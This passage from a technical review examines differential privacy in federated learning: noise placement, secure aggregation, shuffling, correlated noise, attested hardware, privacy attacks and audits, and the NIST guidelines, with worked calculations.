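Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting gradients. With a regulariser, each client's gradient is the sum of a recommendation part and a regularisation part, and this sum is clipped as a whole. Suppose the recommendation part has length 1 and the regularisation part has length 3, at right angles. Their sum has length 3.2, so clipping it to C = 1 shortens the recommendation part to 0.32, while the noise stays the same. If the two parts instead point in opposite directions, the clipped sum makes the recommendations worse.

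To check this, they tracked the hybrid's gradients during training at ε = 10. Each part's signal-to-noise ratio stayed below what a single objective could reach, and the two parts' gradients pointed in opposing directions for much of the run.

If that is the cause, IFedNCF could avoid much of the accuracy loss. The regulariser compares two tables that depend only on what the server already knows and the client's own noised updates. Its gradient can therefore be computed without the private data, so the client could leave it out of the clipped vector and apply it after adding noise, as post-processing.

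The server's ridge regression probably helps PMFRec too, although the experiments do not test this. Clients in IFedNCF receive the averaged article table with all its noise, whereas clients in PMFRec receive only tables that the server has predicted from article features. On CiteULike, each article has 300 features, so the regression keeps about 2% of the squared noise. On XING-5000, each of the 11,290 items has 2,738 features, so it keeps about 24%. PMFRec loses twice as large a share of its recall on XING-5000 as on CiteULike, which fits this explanation, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

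Much of the remaining accuracy may not come from the uploads. The user embedding and the scoring network train on the device without noise, and the server's features describe each article well even before training. At the smallest clipping norm Lim and colleagues tried, 0.00001, an average user's 300 clipped gradients could move the article table by at most 0.003 in total, even at the highest learning rate. A run in which clients uploaded only noise would show how much the private uploads contribute.

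### Results on images and text

Studies with large clients or small models report much smaller losses. On the handwritten-character task of Behnia and colleagues, for example, a total ε of 2 reduced accuracy by at most half a point. This fits the bound of Auddy and colleagues, in which privacy causes little loss when each client holds many records.

Nair and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 clients on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, at ε of 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. In their method, DP-FedSOFIM, the server post-processes the averaged gradient by rescaling it with a running average of earlier noised gradients. At ε = 10, this raised final accuracy over plain private gradient descent by up to 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on PathMNIST. It also reached 95% of the plain method's final accuracy in about a fifth as many rounds. However, its clients add less noise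 than local privacy against the server would require, as explained below.

Nair and colleagues also found that SCAFFOLD, which corrects for differences between clients, does worse as noise increases because its correction vectors become noisy too. A method that helps in non-private training can therefore lose its advantage under local noise.

In a survey table in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, every entry for local privacy trains a small convolutional network, a linear classifier or a topic model, and the entries with millions of clients train only linear classifiers. Several entries with a trusted server train larger networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The stated budgets for local privacy range from 0.1 to 78.5, so knowing that a system uses local differential privacy tells a reader little about how strong the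 protection is.

### More clients and smaller uploads

Recruiting more users requires no additional trust, but the noise on the average falls only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many users. About 4.2 million users would have to take part in a single round for the noise on the recommender's average to shrink to length C. Lim and colleagues tested noise only on the two datasets with the fewest users, although they also had versions of XING with 10,000 and 20,000 users.

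When clients hold different amounts of data, weighting them well also improves accuracy. Under a record-level guarantee, the standard deviation of the noise on a client's mean gradient is inversely proportional to its number of records. Auddy and colleagues derive the weights that minimise their error bound, and when noise dominates, a client's weight should grow with the square of its number of records. A hospital with ten times as many patients as another then gets a hundred times the weight. Their analysis assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution. Where patients differ between hospitals, these weights would make the model mostly reflect the largest hospitals at the expense of the others.

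At a fixed noise level per coordinate, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training fewer parameters shortens it. A common way to do this is to train only the last layer of a network pretrained on public data, keeping the rest frozen. Nair and colleagues train on frozen features from ResNet-20, a small image network. The standard version has about 270,000 parameters and produces 64 features, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 650 parameters. Its noise vector is about 20 times shorter than if the whole network were trained.

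For their chest radiographs, Sinhal and colleagues start from a pretrained ResNet-50, which has about 23.5 million weights. If the hospitals train all of them, the noise at each step has a length between 2,400C and 4,800C, while the sum of 32 clipped gradients is at most 32C long. Training only the last layer, with about 20,000 weights, would reduce the noise to between 72C and 143C. Pretraining also reduces the number of steps needed, which leaves more of the privacy budget for each one.

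Using a pretrained model requires no additional trust in the server, but the privacy guarantee does not cover the data used to pretrain it. If those data include personal photographs or messages, the noise does not protect their owners. The accuracy gain also depends on how well the features learned from public data suit the private task.

The recommender's uploads would be smaller if clients trained the map from 300 article features to 64 coordinates, which has 19,200 parameters. The noise on the average would fall from 27.6C to about 4.1C. But clients would need the article features, which the company wants to keep secret. Unpenalized linear regression on the server removes the same share of the noise and keeps the features secret.

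### Secure aggregation and divided noise

In all the methods so far, the server sees each client's upload. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual choice as one between adding excessive noise on each device and trusting the server to be honest. Secure aggregation is a third option, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the uploads but not the individual uploads.

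One version uses masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Every upload looks random on its own, but the masks cancel in the sum. Another version splits each upload into random shares. A client with the number 7 might send 123, −300 and 184 to three different servers. Each server adds up the shares from all clients, and the three totals add up to the sum of the original numbers. No one learns a client's number unless all three servers pool their shares.

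Because the server sees only the sum, the clients can divide the noise between them. If the sum needs noise with variance (σC)², each of n clients adds independent noise with variance (σC)²/n. In the recommender, each user would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03C instead of 2.2C, and the noise on the average would fall from 27.6C to 0.37C, the same as with a trusted server.

Protection against the server then depends entirely on secure aggregation. If the operator could read a single upload from the recommender with its noise divided this way, the privacy ratio for one step would be about 68 instead of 0.91, and the operator could distinguish two reading histories with opposite gradients with near certainty.

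DP-FedSOFIM divides the noise this way, with each of its n clients adding 1/n of the noise variance to the sum of its clipped gradients. But in the algorithm that Nair and colleagues list, clients send these updates directly to the server, without secure aggregation. With 20 clients, the noise in each update has a standard deviation 4.5 times smaller than that of the full noise. If the full noise gives a total ε of 1 at δ = 0.00001, the total ε against a server that reads individual updates is about 5.4. A total ε of 10 becomes about 77.

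Dividing the noise among clients also requires most of them to follow the protocol. If half of them drop out or add no noise, the sum has half the intended variance, and the privacy ratio rises by 41%. Clients can guard against this by adding somewhat more noise than their share. Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, so clients round their gradients and draw noise from a discrete distribution that approximates the Gaussian.

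*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* combines noise on the client with secret sharing between several servers, and reports much higher accuracy than local noise alone. Because secret sharing does not change the sum, any gain in accuracy must come from adding less noise on each client, which is safe only while at least one server does not collude.

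Secure aggregation would also prevent the recommender's server from fitting a personal map for each user, because it could no longer read individual uploads. Without these maps and without noise, PMFRec has a recall of 0.2675 on CiteULike, 9% below the full method but higher than the 0.2274 it reaches with the maps and local noise at ε = 4. Removing the maps might therefore reduce accuracy less than adding local noise, though the smaller central noise would also lower the 0.2675 somewhat.

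### Shuffling

Shuffling offers a similar gain with a simpler intermediary. Each client adds its own noise and sends the result to a shuffler, which removes the names and shuffles the uploads before passing them to the server. The server can read every upload but cannot tell which client sent it.

The survey from the opening section shows why this helps. Each respondent tells the truth with probability 2/3, which by itself gives ε = 0.69. Suppose 5,551 people answer and the interviewer sees only the unnamed replies, which amounts to seeing the number who said yes. Changing one person's true answer moves the expected count by 1/3, but randomness in the other replies gives the count a standard deviation of 35. The privacy ratio of the count is therefore only about 0.01.

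The gain from shuffling shrinks when each client adds little noise, because an upload then resembles its sender's data and no one else's. It disappears if the server can link a person's uploads across rounds, for example by network address. The survey table above lists five studies of federated training with shuffling, which used between 100 and 60,000 clients.

Shuffling does not suit the recommender as Lim and colleagues designed it. The server sends each user a different starting table, and the user returns that table with a noised change, so the server can often match it to the one it sent and identify the user. Fitting the personal map also requires the sender's identity.

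Clients must trust the shuffler not to reveal who sent what. If it colludes with the server, each client is protected only by its own noise. That is still more protection than clients get when they divide the noise among themselves without secure aggregation, which leaves an exposed upload almost unprotected.

### Noise that cancels across steps

The methods above use fresh, independent noise at every step. Correlated noise instead subtracts part of the previous draw. At step t, the system releases the clipped gradient plus

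z_t − λz_{t−1},

where z_t is a new Gaussian draw with standard deviation s and λ is a constant such as 0.9. After T steps without momentum, the total noise in the model is proportional to

z_T + (1 − λ)(z_1 + … + z_{T−1}).

For T = 300 and λ = 0.9, its variance is 4s², compared with 300s² for independent noise.

An observer who sees all the releases can undo the correlation in the noise by taking a weighted sum of them, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. This leaves a similar sum of the clipped gradients plus the single independent draw z_t. As with momentum built from raw gradients, one client's contribution affects many of these sums, so s has to be larger.

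How much s must rise depends on how often a client takes part. With λ = 0.9, s must rise by a factor of 2.3 if a client contributes to only one step, but the noise variance in the final model is still 14 times lower than with independent noise. If the client contributes to all 300 steps, s must rise almost tenfold, and the final variance is 27% higher than with independent noise. Correlated noise would therefore not help the recommender, where every user takes part in every round.

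A phone that takes part only once has no earlier noise to cancel. Correlating noise between phones requires one party to draw it for all of them, so the method needs a trusted server or a substitute for one. Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, note that existing versions assume the server follows the protocol. That assumption is hard to remove because the noise at each step depends on earlier steps, and clients may drop out or cheat. The paper proposes combining protected hardware with checks by the clients.

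A hospital with a record-level guarantee can use correlated noise without trusting anyone else, because it draws all the noise for its own records. The hospital in the section on totals has 5,000 records and trains for 9,750 steps. If it processes its 39 batches in the same order in every pass, it uses each record only once every 39 steps. Correlated noise with λ = 0.95 would then make the standard deviation of the noise in its final model about five times smaller at the same total guarantee. Poisson sampling would reduce the noise nearly sixfold in the same example, but only if the server never learns which records are in each batch.

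### Attested server hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the people who run the machine can't read it. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, which is called attestation. Clients can therefore let a server add the noise without trusting the server's owner.

Google announced such a system on 2 October 2026 in a Google Research blog post, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. A paper with the same title, by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), describes the design. Each device encrypts its training data and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process the data. A separate service, also running in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The operator sees only what these programs release, such as noised models. Google publishes the policies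 and programs in a public log, so outsiders can check how the training adds noise.

This departs from the original idea of federated learning, because encrypted raw data leave the device. In return, the server can do the training, and devices no longer need to stay available while it runs.

If an operator could restart training from an old checkpoint, each rerun would produce the same result with fresh noise, and averaging the copies would reduce the noise. The system from Daly and colleagues also prevents this by letting a failed program restart only from a point at or after its last released result.

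For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days and used data from 8.5 million devices, or 24% of those available. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. With more devices, each one takes part less often, which makes correlated noise more effective.

Training an English model required less noise when each device took part less often. At 5,000 rounds in the old system, a device could take part up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between appearances. In the new system, with 11.8 million uploads, a device took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16 for the same total guarantee.

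The noise is small compared with the recommender's. Daly and colleagues combine data from 6,500 devices in each round. Ignoring the correlation, a noise multiplier of 5.16 adds noise of length about 2.5C to the average, even for a model with 10 million parameters, the largest they have trained. If every device added that much noise itself, the noise in the average would have a length of about 200C.

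In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues report the total privacy loss as zCDP, which equals μ²/2 for a Gaussian release. It fell from 0.641 to 0.215, so the privacy ratio μ for the whole run fell from about 1.13 to 0.66. An observer choosing between two equally likely versions of a device's data would guess right at most 63% of the time, down from 71%. In the recommender, whose total ratio is 15.7, that limit is practically 100%.

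The system cannot claim the further gain from amplification by subsampling, because the operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably inside the hardware, or fetching more uploads than each round needs so that the operator cannot tell which ones the round used.

For a fixed total number of device contributions, larger groups per round improve the signal-to-noise ratio. But the required noise jumps each time any device has to take part one more time. With 10 million devices and 6,500 per round, these jumps come after about 1,540 and 3,080 rounds, so the best times to stop training are just before those points.

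The guarantee depends on the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected processors have known limitations, and that an operator may learn something from side channels such as timing. Clients must also trust the chip makers, AMD and Intel, and rely on someone to inspect the published programs. If the protection fails, the operator could read the raw data, whereas a breached server under local privacy exposes only noised uploads.

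Speed also limits protected hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) finds that protected general-purpose processors are too slow to run full training alone, and proposes combining them with ordinary, untrusted graphics cards. For statistics, where the computations are simpler, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines protected hardware with secure aggregation.

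## Does the promised protection hold against real attacks and in real code?

A differential privacy guarantee limits how often an attacker can succeed at a specific test. At the record level, this is a membership test, in which the attacker sees the release and decides whether a given record was in the training data. At the client level, the attacker decides which of two complete histories a user has.

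The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker says yes when the true answer is no, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says yes when it is right. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the outputs at which the attacker says yes, and then to those at which the attacker says no, gives two limits:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ and TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ).

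At a 1% false-positive rate, ε = 0.1 limits an attack's true-positive rate to 1.1%, barely better than guessing. The limit rises to 55% at ε = 4 and 99.996% at ε = 10.

For Gaussian noise the exact limit is lower. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state it as

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table compares the two limits at a 1% false-positive rate and δ = 0.00001.

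| μ | ε | Highest TPR according to ε and δ | Highest TPR according to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 80% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 99.996% | 37% |

A large ε can therefore make a moderate guarantee look worthless. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines the ε of 19.61 reported for the 2020 US Census. Taken alone, that figure allows a test with a 1% false-positive rate to succeed almost every time. The Census Bureau converted it from a guarantee stated in another form. That original guarantee limits the test's true-positive rate to about 70%, which is still high but is the same limit that ε = 4.25 would give.

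The recommender's total ε of 182 does not improve in this way, because its μ of 15.7 also allows an attack success rate of practically 100%. An attack may still fail, but the guarantee puts almost no limit on its success rate.

### How quickly repeated uploads add up

At a stated ε of 4 per step, the recommender's noise limits an operator with a 1% false-positive rate to a true-positive rate of 7.8% after one upload, 38% after five, 71% after ten and 96% after twenty.

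These limits apply to the worst case, in which the two histories give opposite clipped gradients at every step. Measured leakage can be far lower, depending on which pair of histories the experimenter chooses.

### Rebuilding photographs from one upload

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs training photographs from a single clipped and noised upload. The attacker is a malicious server that designs the model and sends the victim a modified version. It does not know the victim's images, clipping norm or noise level.

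The attack works because, in a fully connected layer, the gradient of a unit's weights for a single image equals the image multiplied by the gradient of that unit's bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore recovers the image. When a batch contains several images, their gradients mix, so the server adds a layer of about a thousand units in which each image activates only one unit and different images usually activate different units.

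Clipping does not prevent the division, because it scales both gradients by the same factor. To overcome the noise, the modified model blanks out the background of each photograph, which leaves more of the clipped gradient's length for the subject. It also repeats each bias gradient 500 times so that the server can average the copies, and includes entries whose true gradient is zero so that the server can measure the noise.

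You and colleagues tested batches of 16 images at a stated ε of 10. The reconstructions scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 across four image datasets, measured against the originals with their backgrounds removed. Earlier attacks scored at most 0.22, about the same as random images. Larger batches made the reconstructions worse.

The stated ε of 10 does not describe the protection these clients had. You et al. took their noise formula from earlier federated systems. It sets the standard deviation to 2C/(mε), where m is the number of records a client holds. With C = 10 and m = 1,000, that is 0.002 per coordinate, or 0.0002C. At the same stated ε, Lim et al. add noise with a standard deviation of 0.88C.

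Dividing by m would suit a client that clips each record's gradient and averages over all 1,000 records. In the attacked procedure, the client clips the gradient of a 16-image batch as a whole, so the sensitivity is 2C = 20. For ε = 10 and the stated δ of 0.01, the exact condition requires noise of about 7, which is 3,500 times the noise used. Even if the sensitivity were 2C/m, the noise used would be less than half the minimum for any useful δ, and the true δ at ε = 10 would be about 0.9999.

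Noise of 7, which the guarantee requires, would very probably defeat this attack. If the clipped gradient's whole length were spread evenly over the 2.4 million pixel values in the batch, each entry would be about 0.006, which is three times the noise in the experiment but only about a thousandth of the required noise.

The noise was also calibrated for one upload, not a whole run. The experiment shows that systems using this formula with whole-batch clipping are vulnerable, but it does not show that a client with a valid guarantee of ε = 10 is vulnerable.

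### What attacks can and cannot prove

A successful attack contradicts a privacy claim only if the attacker does better than the stated ε and δ allow. When ε is large, an attack can succeed without contradicting the theorem.

A failed attack does not prove privacy either, since the attack may have been too weak. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) calculate how much leakage a membership test can miss. Suppose a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand is run on 1,000 training records. One flag is expected by chance, and only four or more would differ clearly from chance. For the test to reach four flags with 95% probability, about seven records must leak if it finds every leaking record, and about 68 if it finds one in ten.

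An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker can control. Brännvall and colleagues describe experiments by Nasr and others in which attackers who could choose the whole dataset and alter the training steps came close to the theoretical limit. Attacks were much weaker when the attacker could do neither. A malicious federated server has some of this control, because it chooses the model at which each client computes its gradient.

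### Auditing

An audit uses an attack to estimate how large ε must be. The auditor runs the procedure many times on each of two inputs, guesses the input from each output, and counts the errors. Rearranging the first limit above gives the formula in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR_L − δ) / FPR_U ).

TPR_L is a lower confidence bound on the true-positive rate, and FPR_U is an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that an audit result above the claimed ε is evidence of a violation.

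An audit of this kind could catch a mistake in the recommender's sensitivity. Suppose the code used a sensitivity of C instead of 2C at a stated ε of 4. The auditor passes the noise function a gradient of length C and then its negative, a million times each, and sets the threshold to give about 100 false positives on one input. About 28,500 guesses on the other input would then be correct. With 95% confidence bounds on each rate, the formula gives ε ≥ 5.5, which disproves the claim. With correct noise, the same audit would give a lower bound of about 3.0, which is consistent with the stated 4.

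The number of trials limits the largest ε that an audit can demonstrate, as *UniAud* (2025) notes. With 1,000 trials on each input and no wrong guesses, the 95% lower bound on ε is only about 5.8. Demonstrating an ε of 182 by counting errors would take about 10⁷⁹ trials. For Gaussian noise, the auditor can instead estimate μ from the distance between the average outputs and calculate ε from μ.

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2023) audits single rounds of federated training using canaries, which are examples crafted to be as easy as possible to detect in a round's noised update. In realistic settings, the ε measured per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical bound. This gap may reflect a cautious bound, a weak attack or both, so it doesn't justify reducing the noise.

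### Faults that make a correct proof irrelevant

In You and colleagues' experiment, clients clip the gradient of a whole batch but add noise calibrated for per-record clipping. The code runs normally, and the model may even be more accurate because the noise is too small for the promised protection.

The reported ε can be too low when the code samples batches differently from the analysis. If the hospital from the section on totals shuffled its records but calculated ε as if it had used Poisson sampling, it would report an ε of about 6 when it could prove only 64.

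Floating-point numbers are spaced more closely near zero, and this can reveal a gradient despite the added noise. Suppose a gradient is either 0 or 1, and the client adds noise in 32-bit arithmetic. If the gradient is 1, an output near 0.001 requires noise near −0.999, where the available numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the output is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴. If the gradient is 0, the output is the noise itself, and the available numbers near 0.001 are 2⁻³³ apart. If the noise generator uses that full precision, about 511 of every 512 outputs it produces near 0.001 could not have come from a gradient of 1, so they reveal that the gradient is 0. Clients can avoid this by rounding gradients to a fixed grid and drawing noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution on the same grid.

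**Predictable noise.** Ordinary random number generators calculate their sequence from a starting number, the seed. A 32-bit seed allows only 4.3 billion possible sequences, few enough for a server operator to try them all. In the recommender, about 99% of the rows in a user's gradient are zero, so those rows of the upload contain only noise. The operator could use them to identify the seed, then subtract the noise from the other rows. Clients need a cryptographic generator with an unpredictable seed, and must never reuse a noise value.

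The company that runs the server often also writes the app that is supposed to clip gradients and add noise. The app could upload raw gradients instead, either by malicious design or because of a programming error, and users would see no difference.

### DataGuard: checks in the hardware

Sanjaya and colleagues designed DataGuard to protect clients from such apps. It adds checks to accelerators, the specialised chips that train neural networks. It assumes that the training app may be malicious but that the client's hardware and system software are trustworthy.

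The chip labels every 512-byte block of data in its memory. The app can run any computation, but the results count as sensitive unless they come from a special instruction that adds noise. While adding noise, the chip sums the squares of the values it receives. At the end of the round, a second instruction checks that the L2 norm of those values is at most C and increases a counter. A trusted program lets data leave the device only if it has the right label, passed the norm check and fits within the privacy budget.

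The app can add noised gradients together on the chip and keep the label, which is safe by post-processing. DataGuard blocks program branches that depend on sensitive data, which prevents some of the side outputs described earlier. An extended version supports per-example clipping, draws the batches itself, and stops the app from reusing results from earlier batches.

In simulations of four accelerators, the basic version of DataGuard slowed training by 0.09% to 0.20% on average, and the extended version by 0.31% to 0.55%. The basic checks increased the chip's area by about 0.01%. DataGuard does not work on ordinary graphics processors, does not track computation on the main processor, and relies on trusted software to generate the noise.

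The hardware also enforces whatever formula the trusted program uses, here the classical one. For You and colleagues' settings, that formula would add noise of 6.2 instead of 0.002, which is enough to block the attack in practice but still below the 7 that the guarantee requires. The extended version calculates the total ε as q√n · ε for n steps with sampling probability q, which leaves out constant factors. For the hospital with Poisson sampling, this rule would give about 5.0 instead of about 6. An exact accountant would fix both errors without changing the chip.

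### The NIST guidelines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) on 6 March 2025, replacing a draft from December 2023. NIST intends the guidelines to help organisations judge software vendors' claims.

Brännvall and colleagues summarise its main points. An ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 count as reasonable. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20, but those at the upper end do not always provide meaningful protection. An evaluator should also check δ, the unit of privacy (one record or everything about a person), the variant of differential privacy and the total privacy loss over all analyses of the same data. A guarantee converted from another variant should include the original parameters, because conversion loses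 precision.

The guidelines also encourage organisations to assess the risk of the final release, especially if ε is above 1. They say audits can find errors but cannot prove that a guarantee holds. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais compared writing differentially private software to writing cryptography, since both are easy to get wrong, and recommended using existing libraries where possible. They also warned that a breach of the raw data voids the guarantee, so a phone or hospital still needs ordinary security.

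Lim and colleagues state ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but not the total privacy loss for the run, which is far above the range NIST discusses. Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious conversion, so an ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of 0.2. Keeping the total μ to 0.2 over 300 rounds would take noise of about 173C at every step, instead of 2.2C.
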